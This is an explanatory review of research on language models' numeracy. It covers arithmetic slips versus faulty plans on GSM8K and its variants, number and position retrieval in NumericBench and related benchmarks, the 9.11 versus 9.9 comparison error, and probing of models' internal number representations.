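The gains show that arithmetic errors had been lowering the model's score, but the model still failed on most problems. Two versions of GPT-2 calculated more accurately after the exercises but scored slightly lower on GSM8K when they had few worked solutions. Gangwar and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic training made these models harder to adapt to word problems.

High scores could also come from memory, since GSM8K is public and a model may have seen the test problems in training. Changing the numbers guards against this, at least for the calculations. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced each number with another of the same length, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a wrong result from a sound plan in only 0.1% of 5,000 problems, so it can evidently do this arithmetic even if it remembers the original problems.

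### From two digits to seven

Most numbers in GSM8K are small. Shrestha and colleagues found that 94.9% of the values in its questions and answers were below 1,000. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues criticize exam problems in general for using deliberately simple numbers.

The appendix to *GSM-Symbolic* reports that Gemma 2 9B's calculations on GSM8K were right 99.8% of the time for one-digit numbers and 95.9% for five-digit numbers. In separate tests with questions such as "What is x plus y?", Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium added and subtracted numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Most final answers in GSM8K and its GSM-Symbolic variants have fewer than five digits.

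The appendix uses these results to justify using small numbers in a test meant for logic. If models calculate almost perfectly in this range, a wrong answer probably reflects a faulty plan. But the small numbers also make GSM-Symbolic poorly suited to detecting weak arithmetic.

Shrestha and colleagues built GSM-Ranges to test numbers outside this range. They started from 100 GSM8K problems that contain only one- and two-digit numbers. They left out problems that involve division or fractions, because random numbers could produce nonsense such as half a person. They then created six levels, the first of which keeps the number of digits the same. The others draw numbers from 100 to 1,000, from 1,000 to 10,000 and so on, up to 1 million to 10 million. Each level has 50 versions of every problem.

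To keep the answers manageable, they enlarged only one factor in a multiplication. Judy, the dance teacher from the earlier example, therefore teaches millions of classes, but her class size and fee are still two-digit numbers.

To classify the errors, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the solutions into programs. GPT-4o tended to repair faulty plans when given the whole problem, so they gave it only a list of the problem's numbers, which was enough to correct miscopied ones. They checked 200 of the resulting classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

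The table shows both kinds of error for five of the models, as percentages of all problems. A "slip" is a wrong result despite a sound plan.

| Model | Slips, same digits | Slips, 100 to 1,000 | Slips, millions | Faulty plans, same digits | Faulty plans, 100 to 1,000 | Faulty plans, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.6 | 14.7 | 37.2 | 24.3 | 30.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9 | 25.1 | 68.8 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 19.4 |
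| Mistral 7B | 9.3 | 25.1 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4 | 3.8 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o both solved 96 of the 100 original problems. With numbers in the millions, Qwen solved 73.7% and GPT-4o 89.5%, a difference of almost 16 points. Some models lost accuracy just past two digits. Llama 3.2 3B solved 81 of the original problems, but only about 58% when the numbers were between 100 and 1,000. A GSM8K score, high or low, is a poor guide to how well a model solves problems with numbers of other sizes.

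The rise in faulty plans is harder to explain, because the right plan is the same at every level. If planning and arithmetic were fully separate, larger numbers would affect p but not s. For most models they affected both, though arithmetic slips usually increased much faster than faulty plans. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few word problems with large numbers in training.

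The models could still find the right plan when the numbers were larger. Shrestha and colleagues gave four of the models up to 48 attempts at each problem and counted the problems that got a sound plan at least once. After 48 attempts, the count for problems with numbers in the millions was within two of the count for problems with small numbers.

Shrestha and colleagues also collected the sums that models had got wrong inside word problems and gave them to the models again on their own. The models did much better, which the researchers take as a sign that the surrounding words interfere with the arithmetic. But the comparison is biased towards that conclusion because it used only sums the models had already got wrong, and almost any new wording would have turned some of those errors into correct answers. A fairer test would also include sums that the models had got right the first time.

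The reasoning model o3-mini was almost as accurate with larger numbers, but it did more work to get its answers. Its responses averaged 253 tokens on the original problems and 580 on those with numbers in the millions. Only part of this increase can be extra work, because longer numbers themselves take up more tokens.

### Weak numeracy or weak reasoning?

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known criticism of GSM8K scores, a team at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4% and Gemma 2 9B from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The team hypothesizes that models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

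Lower scores after a change of numbers could also mean weak arithmetic, particularly if the new numbers are larger. Ivanova and colleagues found signs of such an increase in the template that the paper uses as its example. The original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template uses 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't reproduce the original problem.

They then measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate the chance of getting all three of the template's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6% with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% with those from the template. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Because the calculation covers a single template, it shows only that arithmetic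 could explain much of a drop.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the whole set and confirmed that the numbers in the new questions tend to be larger than in the originals. They also reran 20 of the models and found that only eight had a statistically significant drop, one too large to attribute easily to chance. When they allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. This doesn't prove that number size caused those four drops, because with only 100 original problems for comparison, a real effect can easily fall short of significance.

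More telling is what happened when Długosz and colleagues had the models write a short program and let a computer run it. Larger numbers then no longer went with significantly lower accuracy. They also tried other ways of presenting the worked examples, and the eight models responded differently:

- **Phi-2** still did worse on the new versions when the examples had new wording, but not when it wrote programs. This points to weak arithmetic.
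- **Gemma 2B** stopped doing significantly worse when the examples began with a list of the given quantities. It seems to have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
- **Gemma 2 9B** and **Mathstral 7B** did significantly worse only with the standard examples, and the size of the numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that these models were repeating patterns learned in training.

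The score formula supports this reading of Gemma 2 9B. In its solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. With four calculations per problem, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the actual drop was 7.9 points.

In a reply to its critics, *GSM-Symbolic* points to the versions in which only the names change. Gemma 2 9B failed some of these even though it had solved the original problems. Larger numbers can't explain those failures, because the calculations are identical. The paper concedes that its results are not significant under its critics' statistical assumptions, but it rejects those assumptions. It argues that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names, so a success rate is the wrong way to describe understanding. The critics are right that the paper gave arithmetic too little weight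 as an explanation, but the renamed problems show a weakness unrelated to the size of the numbers.

#### Extra conditions and irrelevant details

The team also made the problems longer. In one, the solver must find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs less per minute after the first 10 minutes. A harder version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also includes a discount on bills above $10. Across the three levels of difficulty, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% to 41.8%.

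Longer problems need more calculations, so arithmetic alone should account for some of this fall. But the share of correct equations was still 97.1% on the hardest set. Even if the number of calculations had doubled from four to eight, the formula would predict a score of about 67%. Most of the remaining 25-point gap must have come from planning.

In a last set of problems, the team added a detail that should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these problems, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 77.4%. Phi-3-mini scored 18.0%, compared with 85.0% on the original GSM8K problems.

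Very little of this is a failure of arithmetic. The models correctly subtracted 5 from Sunday's 88 kiwis and added 44, 58 and 83. In another example, Liam buys school supplies, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model reduced every price by 10%, worked out that 24 erasers at $6.075 cost $145.80, and correctly added everything up to $261.90. But Liam should pay today's prices, which come to $291.

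Such answers are weaker evidence of poor reasoning when the added detail could be relevant. Someone who mentions five small kiwis might well want them left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its dataset, so Opus wrote new details for the test. Before any filtering, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper.

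OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted the details and classified only 117 of 945 as irrelevant. For example, it kept a remark about unpaid days off in an earlier month but rejected one saying that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Opus kept more of the details, about a third, and the drop disappeared on those problems too.

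The result suggests that many of the apparent failures came from reasonable readings of unclear questions, but it can't establish how many of Apple's own questions were unclear. The question about Liam is clear, since it asks what he should pay "now", and o1-preview still got it wrong.

### Saturation

GSM8K no longer separates the leading models. In *GSM-Symbolic*'s tests in 2024, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview all scored between 94.2% and 95.2%, a range of about 13 test problems. After checking and repairing the problems, Cobbe and colleagues found that people still disagreed about the answers to 1.7% of a sample. At that rate, about 22 problems in the test set may have no clear right answer, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores.

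On the hardest type of phone-call problem, which has two extra conditions, the four models scored from 72.4% (GPT-4o-mini) to 94.0% (o1-preview).

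## Finding numbers in lists and tables

Numeric retrieval is the skill of finding a particular number, or its position, in a list or table. A GSM8K problem contains only a handful of numbers, most of which the solver usually needs, whereas answering a question about a year of share prices may require only one number out of thousands. The question may give content to search for ("What was the closing price on 19 June?") or a position ("What is the 40th number in the list?").

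Li and colleagues built NumericBench to test this skill and five others. They argue that GLUE, SuperGLUE and GSM8K don't test work with numbers buried in long, messy data. NumericBench covers number skills far better than those benchmarks do, but it is much better at covering these skills than at isolating them.

### Six abilities, six datasets

Three of the abilities have one dataset each. For number recognition, the model counts the numbers in a string of 50 to 200 random letters and digits. For arithmetic, it adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers with three decimal places. For logic reasoning, it predicts the next number in a sequence that follows a rule.

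The other three abilities are retrieval, comparison and summary. The questions for each cover lists of random numbers, daily share-trading records and weather records. The share records have 18 attributes, such as closing price and trading volume.

| Data | Retrieval | Comparison | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | What is the index of the first −3095? | Which index holds the smallest number between indices 20 and 80? | What is the average index of the 30 largest numbers? |
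| Share tables | When did the closing price first reach 61.76 yuan? | Of the 45 days with the highest trading value, which had the lowest closing price? | On how many days was the closing price above the opening price? |
| Weather tables | When did the dew point last drop below 9.15°C? | When was the air pressure highest, among days with cloud cover below 9%? | What was the average temperature when humidity exceeded 78.56%? |

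An index is a number's position in the list. Each of these nine question types has 500 short inputs and 500 long ones. In the group's published data files, TreeAILab's *NumericBench*, a short list has 100 numbers and a long one has 1,000. List questions average about 3,700 tokens, and table questions about 27,000.

The model chooses from eight options in all nine types and in the sequences, so random guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. The wrong options can be very close to the right one. One question asks for the largest sum of three neighbouring numbers in a list, and its options all lie between 21,501.7 and 21,502.9, so a rough estimate isn't enough to choose between them.

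### Short answers and long ones

Li and colleagues tested 12 models. The table shows the accuracy of four of them, in percent, with the short and long inputs combined.

| | Chance | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Three students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, lists | 12.5 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 96.8 | 73.6 | 100 |
| Retrieval, shares | 12.5 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 100 |
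| Retrieval, weather | 12.5 | 48.8 | 27.6 | 78.1 | 93.6 | 100 |
| Comparison, lists | 12.5 | 30.6 | 27.0 | 84.5 | 64.5 | 100 |
| Comparison, shares | 12.5 | 33.0 | 22.5 | 69.9 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Comparison, weather | 12.5 | 64.2 | 35.8 | 83.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Summary, lists | 12.5 | 11.6 | 21.8 | 68.6 | 62.1 | 100 |
| Summary, shares | 12.5 | 17.4 | 13.0 | 68.5 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Summary, weather | 12.5 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 100 |

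The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 61.7% on every one of the nine question types, while none of the other ten models scored above 64.2% on any of them.

Much of this gap comes from how the models answered. The prompt asked for only the chosen option. Llama 3.3 70B, a model without reasoning training, wrote five tokens per answer, about enough for "The answer is B". A person who had to name the smallest of 61 numbers after one glance would also do badly. On short lists, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 3,000 and 5,400 tokens.

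When Li and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write out its steps, its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 65.2% on list retrieval and from 13.8% to 27.7% on share-table comparison. Its accuracy on share-table summaries stayed at about 17%. Writing out steps therefore helps even a model without special training in reasoning, but doesn't bring it close to the reasoning models.

The perfect human scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report only that three undergraduates took the test, not how many questions they answered or what tools they used. Some questions on long lists require summing the indices of the 300 smallest numbers, which few people would get right by hand. The students presumably had a spreadsheet or answered a small sample. They scored 52.6% on the sequences, below o3-mini (66.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (65.4%).

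### Longer lists and extra columns

Accuracy on lists usually fell when they grew from 100 numbers to 1,000, as these percentages show.

| | GPT-4o, 100 | GPT-4o, 1,000 | o3-mini, 100 | o3-mini, 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1, 100 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 46.6 | 36.8 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 86.4 | 60.8 |
| Comparison | 33.0 | 28.2 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 87.2 | 41.8 |
| Summary | 10.0 | 13.2 | 88.0 | 49.2 | 80.8 | 43.4 |

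Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the difficulty of linking distant parts of a long text. But the long lists also require more work. A question about the smallest number between two indices covers the middle 60% of the list, which is about 60 numbers in a short list and 600 in a long one. A summary question may require finding the positions of 30 numbers in a short list and 300 in a long one. If a model finds each position with 99.9% accuracy, it gets all 30 right 97% of the time, but all 300 only 74% of the time.

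This would explain why o3-mini lost only 4.8 points on retrieval, where it usually has to find one number, but 22.2 on comparison and 38.8 on summaries. DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest that length alone is not the problem. On comparison questions, it scored 41.8% with the long lists, which average about 6,600 tokens, and 98.6% with the long weather tables, which average over 36,000. Each table row has far more tokens than a list entry, so the tables may well have fewer items to compare.

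Li and colleagues also added two, four or six irrelevant columns, such as dividends per share, to the tables and tested five models that had no reasoning training. Most became less accurate as the number of columns grew. Extra columns also make the table longer, so the drop in accuracy could be due to distraction, length or both.

Scores near chance limit what such experiments can detect. GPT-4o got 17.4% on both the short and the long share-table summaries, but length may still affect its performance, because its score on the short ones left little room to fall. Across all 12 models and ten multiple-choice tasks, six of the 120 scores are at or below 12.5%. A score that low shows that the model failed at the whole task, but not which part of the task it couldn't do.

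### Counting numbers in a string

The number-recognition test had the lowest scores. GPT-4o counted correctly in 18.2% of the 50-character strings and 4.2% of the 200-character ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B fell from 3.0% to 0.2%. The students again got everything right. The test is not multiple-choice, so the 12.5% baseline does not apply.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are very weak at telling numbers from the surrounding letters. However, the models had to give a count, so one that recognised every number but lost count once would also score zero. Asking for a list of the numbers would have tested recognition more directly. The five models also had no reasoning training, so the results don't show how a model that can go through the string piece by piece would do.

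### What changed between the two versions

Li and colleagues first released the paper in February 2025, without results for any reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's official service was down at the time, and they considered several others too expensive. They treated GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as the state of the art and reported "persistent weaknesses in numerical reasoning". Every model scored below 20% on the sequences.

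The version published at the ACL conference in July 2025 added o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The abstract still reports persistent weaknesses, and the discussion still describes the leading models as performing poorly on all six abilities. The new results contradict this as a general claim. DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.8% of the weather comparisons correctly, and o3-mini answered 99.2% of the retrieval questions on short lists correctly.

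The evidence still supports the narrower claim that models that answer directly are weak at these tasks, and that reasoning models make many mistakes when a question requires hundreds of small steps. Not all newer models have overcome this weakness. On lists of 100 numbers, Ni measured 98.3% for GPT-5.4 but 33.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The weather-retrieval scores also changed for models that appear in both versions. GPT-4o went from 15.4% to 48.8%, DeepSeek-V3 from 10.9% to 27.6%, and the Chinese model GLM-4-Long from 8.4% to 19.4%. Their scores on the other question types stayed the same. In the first version, the task was to find the earliest date on which, for example, humidity exceeded a given value. In the ACL version, it is to find the latest. The file history of TreeAILab also records an update to the weather-retrieval data.

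The new wording is the most likely reason for the change, though it does not explain why the old questions were so hard. GLM-4-Long's 8.4% is too far below 12.5% to be due to chance over 1,000 questions. Either the model often failed to choose an option, or something led it to choose wrong ones. Because the score can triple when one word changes, it is a poor measure of a general skill.

### One list item in detail

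The sample list prompt in the paper begins with these six numbers:

−778.124, −384366.23, −856, −243, −961279, −10

Suppose the task is to find which index from 1 to 4 holds the greatest number in a list. Most programming languages number the first item 0, so these indices refer to the second to fifth items: −384366.23, −856, −243 and −961279. The greatest is −243, at index 3.

| Wrong answer | Mistakes that could produce it |
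|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the number with the most digits to be the greatest |
| 2 | Finding −243 but miscounting its position |
| 4 | Ignoring the minus signs and choosing −961279; finding −243 but miscounting its position; numbering the first item 1 |
| 5 | Ignoring the limits and choosing −10 |

This is a comparison item, but only two of these mistakes are errors of comparison. Numbering the first item 1 is hardly a mistake, because the sample prompt doesn't specify where the numbering starts. The options in the original question are 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 13, so an answer that is off by one can easily match another option.

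Unclear numbering may not be the main problem, though. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one or two solved examples before each question, which could have shown it the numbering convention, but its score on list retrieval stayed at about 44%. This is weak evidence, because the model would have had to work out the convention by counting through the examples.

Three simpler questions would help locate the error. "Which is greatest: −384366.23, −856, −243 or −961279?" tests comparison without using positions. "Which number comes after −856?" tests finding an item by its value. "Counting from 0, what is the index of −243?" tests position alone.

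### Position and content

Many of the list questions involve positions. Six of the eight retrieval templates ask for an index. Of the seven comparison templates, three ask for an index and two more limit the search to a range of indices. If models have trouble with positions, they will score low on these questions even if they understand numbers well.

There is good evidence that language models can struggle to find items by their position in a list. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words and asked for the item at a given position, or the position of a given item. With 20 letters, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B was 83.9% accurate when it counted from the start, but 16.1% accurate when it counted from the end, for example to find the fourth-to-last letter. Yet it could state the length of a list almost perfectly. Even Claude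 Opus 4.6, shown the letters X, V, Z and Y, got the second-to-last one wrong 27% of the time when it answered directly.

Since these lists contained no numbers, the errors can't come from weak numeracy. Writing out steps helped some models here too. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score rose from 63% to 94%, while two smaller models gained nothing. The comparison with NumericBench is imperfect. Its questions about indices count from the start, which Zhang and colleagues found easiest, but its lists are 5 to 50 times as long as the longest in their study.

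Tables show the same split between position and content. *NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of question to ask for single cells from 750 tables. A lookup question describes the content, as in "What is the result on 20 August 1960?", and a locating question gives the row and column numbers.

| Model | Lookup by content (%) | Locating by row and column (%) |
|---|---|---|
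| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0 | 65.9 |

GPT-4o wrote the lookup questions, and the researchers discarded those it then answered incorrectly. This filtering probably raised GPT-4o's lookup score and may have made the questions easier for the other models, but it can hardly explain a gap as wide as Llama's. On the locating questions, models were less accurate with larger tables, and they did better with the first and last rows than with the middle ones.

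The answer to most of NumericBench's table questions is a date, which is written in the row, so the model does not have to count rows. This may be another reason DeepSeek-R1 did better on the tables than on the lists.

### Retrieval questions that need comparison

All the retrieval templates for the tables test comparison as well as retrieval. The prompt defines "reaching" a number as being greater than or equal to it, so to find when a share first reached 61.76 yuan, the model must compare each day's price with 61.76 until one qualifies. Only the list questions include pure retrieval, such as finding the number after −3095.

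On the weather tables, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all did better on comparison than on retrieval, even though Li and colleagues describe retrieval as the foundation for harder tasks such as comparison. GPT-4o scored 64.2% on comparison and 48.8% on retrieval. A retrieval question that asks for the last day with humidity above some value requires checking that no later day qualifies, which may be harder than picking out the highest value for a comparison question. The labels "retrieval" and "comparison" therefore don't reliably indicate what a model has to do to answer each question.

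A model with a low comparison score may still be able to compare numbers. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost every model had perfect accuracy on basic comparison tasks such as sorting. A model may fail a NumericBench comparison question because of the indices, the number of values or the lack of written steps.

### Proposed causes

Li and colleagues suggest five causes for the low scores:

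- **Tokens:** the software splits numbers into chunks without regard to their value, for example 10000 into 100 and 00.
- **Training text:** a model may have seen 246\*369 as a password rather than a multiplication.
- **Training objective:** a model learns to predict the next token, so it writes the 7 of 72 before the 2, although people add from the right.
- **Position encoding:** the model marks each token with its place in the text, so the 12 in 12 + 26 looks different from the 12 in 26 + 12.
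- **Architecture:** there are limits to what a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can compute.

They did not test any of these causes by changing one and measuring the effect. The third cause concerns written sums, so it can't directly explain a wrong choice among eight options, where the model only has to write a letter.

Some of their other results suggest that tokenization, training and architecture are at most partial causes. Llama 3.3 70B gained 20.8 points on list retrieval when it wrote out its steps, with no change to any of the three. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model and split numbers in the same way, but score 27.6% and 93.6% on weather retrieval.

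Li and colleagues also gave the small Llama 3.1 8B extra training on some of the shorter questions. Its retrieval score on unseen lists rose from 24.4% to 62.8%, and its comparison score from 21.1% to 52.3%, without any change to its tokens or position encoding. The same training brought no gains on the share tables, and the weather retrieval score fell from 17.0% to 9.3%. The proposed causes may still make the tasks harder to learn, but these results show that they don't make list retrieval impossible.

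*Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) tests one possible cause more directly. It argues that transformers are good at finding a token by its content but struggle to find it by its position. Transformers that learned addition on short inputs could handle longer ones when the inputs included labels to search for or were laid out so that positions weren't needed. The difficulty in these experiments was locating the right digits rather than doing the arithmetic.

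### The case for mixed questions

NumericBench's questions combine several skills, partly by design. Li and colleagues wanted questions like those an analyst might ask about share prices or the weather, with irrelevant columns and long records. Answering one requires finding the right column, applying a condition and comparing the values that remain. A model that can do each of these separately may still fail to combine them, and a test of only isolated skills would miss that. GPT-4o's score of 37.5% is useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a share table, whatever the cause of its errors.

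This defence works better for the tables than for the lists. Analysts ask when a price first reached some level, but they rarely need the average index of the 30 largest numbers. Even when a task is realistic, its score can't support the explanation that the models fail because they don't understand numbers as quantities.

Researchers can identify the source of an error even on realistic questions if they can inspect the model's steps. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests models that operate phone apps, with tasks that combine finding values, comparing them and calculating. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the calculation tasks. In a manual audit of 1,287 steps, researchers found only one error in perceiving or extracting information and attributed almost all the failures to reasoning. Li and colleagues could not have audited most of their models this way, because those models answered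 with only a single letter. DeepSeek-R1 writes out readable steps, so an audit of its wrong answers could show how often it misread a number, lost its place in the list or compared two values incorrectly.

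## Comparing numbers and judging magnitude

NumericBench's comparison questions put the numbers in a long list or table, so a model that can compare numbers may still answer wrongly. Asking about only two numbers removes that difficulty, but in July 2024 several leading chatbots still said 9.11 was larger than 9.9 when users asked them which was larger.

The question of whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9 grew out of a Chinese television contest. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), Sun Nan received 13.8% of the online vote on *Singer 2024*, and the American Chanté Moore received 13.11%. Some viewers claimed that Moore's share was larger, and one suggested asking an AI. The Chinese chatbots Kimi and Baixiaoying answered incorrectly, then corrected themselves when the user led them through the problem step by step. Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside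 of Scale AI publicised similar failures on X. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9.

The early reports disagree about ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. The Star quotes it as correctly answering that US$9.90 is more than US$9.11, while TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists it among the models that got the comparison wrong. Both may be right, because a chatbot's answer can change with the wording or between attempts. The error also persisted beyond the 2024 models. In February 2025, tinprocoder0908 (2025) posted a screenshot of it in *GPT-4.5 is live in the API!*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

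### Why 9.11?

One popular explanation, given in China Daily's *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, is that the models ignore the decimal point and compare the digits after it as whole numbers, 11 against 9. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B made this mistake in an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025). It correctly noted that 9.11 and 9.8 have the same whole part, then wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Writing out the steps didn't help because the faulty rule was one of them. The example was chosen to show off the paper's own improved version of the model, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

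Ni blames tokenization. The software often splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9, and the model compares the last tokens, 11 and 9. If this were the whole cause, models that read each digit separately would not make the error. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Mistral 7B reads numbers digit by digit. A Mistral model was among those that failed in 2024, but The Star does not identify which one.

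Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, and 9.11 read as a date (11 September) is later than 9.9 (9 September). A model that has seen many version numbers and dates might apply the same order when asked, without context, which number is larger. TechNode reports slight evidence for this. ChatGPT and Kimi gave the right answer once users specified "in terms of numerical value". But the users added this only after a wrong answer, and a chatbot may change its answer just because someone questions it.

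These explanations are hard to separate with numbers alone, because a model that reads decimals either as whole numbers or as version numbers should compare 9.9 and 9.11 incorrectly but 9.90 and 9.11 correctly. Adding context would be a better test. Calling the figures prices in dollars should correct the answer if the model takes them for version numbers, but not if it misreads decimals in general.

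The model might also represent the right order internally but fail to output it. Testing this requires looking inside the network, as *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) does with Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and the answer with "A:", the model always ranked 9.11 above 9.8. When the prompt simply ended in "Answer:", the model was always right. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but the model was set to choose the most probable token at every step, so the repeats add little to a single run, and the results for other pairs are more informative.

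| Pair | Larger number | Answer if decimals are read as whole numbers | Llama 3.1 8B in the "Q:" and "A:" format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Wrong |

Reading the decimals as whole numbers or as version numbers would give the wrong answer for all five pairs. Llama got only two wrong, both with .11. So neither explanation describes a general rule in this model, though five pairs are too few to show what the rule is.

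Sandoval then copied the output of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, from the prompt format that worked into the one that failed. Copying this output at layer 10 of the model's 32 layers corrected the answer for 9.8 and 9.11, and copying it in the opposite direction produced the error. The model could evidently make this comparison, but the prompt's format determined whether it did so correctly.

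However, the same repair failed for 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also reports that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered attention units were enough for the repair, but that the odd-numbered ones never worked. This split is surprising because the numbering is arbitrary, and it needs to be confirmed in other models.

### Pairs in different notations

Yuchi and colleagues found broader evidence that a model can encode the order of two numbers but not give it in its answer. They used pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Their test set has 1,600 of these pairs, with numbers of two to nine digits, and each question followed one solved example in the prompt. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

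The table compares the models' stated answers with those of a simple classifier that reads their internal states. The last two columns show the stated answers after further training. All values are percentages.

| Model | Stated answers | Classifier | After ordinary training | After training with the classifier's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
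| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Yuchi and colleagues also tested two larger models, whose internal states OpenAI does not make available. GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%. Both models made errors at every ratio between the two numbers, but especially when the numbers were close.

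The classifier works on the model's internal state at the last token of the question, which is a list of values h₁, h₂ and so on. In Mistral 7B there are 4,096 of them. The classifier computes

total = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and chooses the first number if the total is positive. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every question. Yuchi and colleagues set them using 8,000 solved pairs, then tested the classifier on the 1,600 new ones.

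A similar formula, trained to estimate the size of each number, had a median error for Mistral 7B of about 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The result on the artificial questions depends heavily on the format, since a formula trained on one notation did much worse on the other.

The size estimates were also so rough that comparing them was no better than guessing when two numbers differed by less than about 15%. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on these pairs, which suggests that these models' internal states contain the result of a comparison as well as two rough sizes. The evidence is weaker for the other three, where the classifier may itself be subtracting one encoded size from the other.

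### What the classifier can and cannot show

The classifier's success shows only that a weighted sum can extract the order, not that the model uses that order to answer. Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether it does, which would have required changing the internal states while a model was answering and checking whether the answer changed.

The classifier also learned from 8,000 solved pairs, while the prompt gave the model only one. After ordinary training on the same 8,000 pairs, the models' stated answers came within five points of the classifier's original score, closing most of the initial 39-point gap.

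Some of the wrong answers had little to do with the size of the numbers. Llama 2 7B chose the same position every time, as mentioned earlier, because of the solved example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example, the model switched to the other position. With up to five solved examples, this bias disappeared in Llama 2 and Mistral, and all the models became more accurate. But when two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models were still at about chance, while the two GPT models were right 75 to 85% of the time.

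Yuchi and colleagues then tested whether clearer internal information leads to better answers. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its errors in predicting text. They added a second term, so that the model also had to make the order of the two numbers easy for the classifier to read:

total error = text error + 0.02 × classifier error

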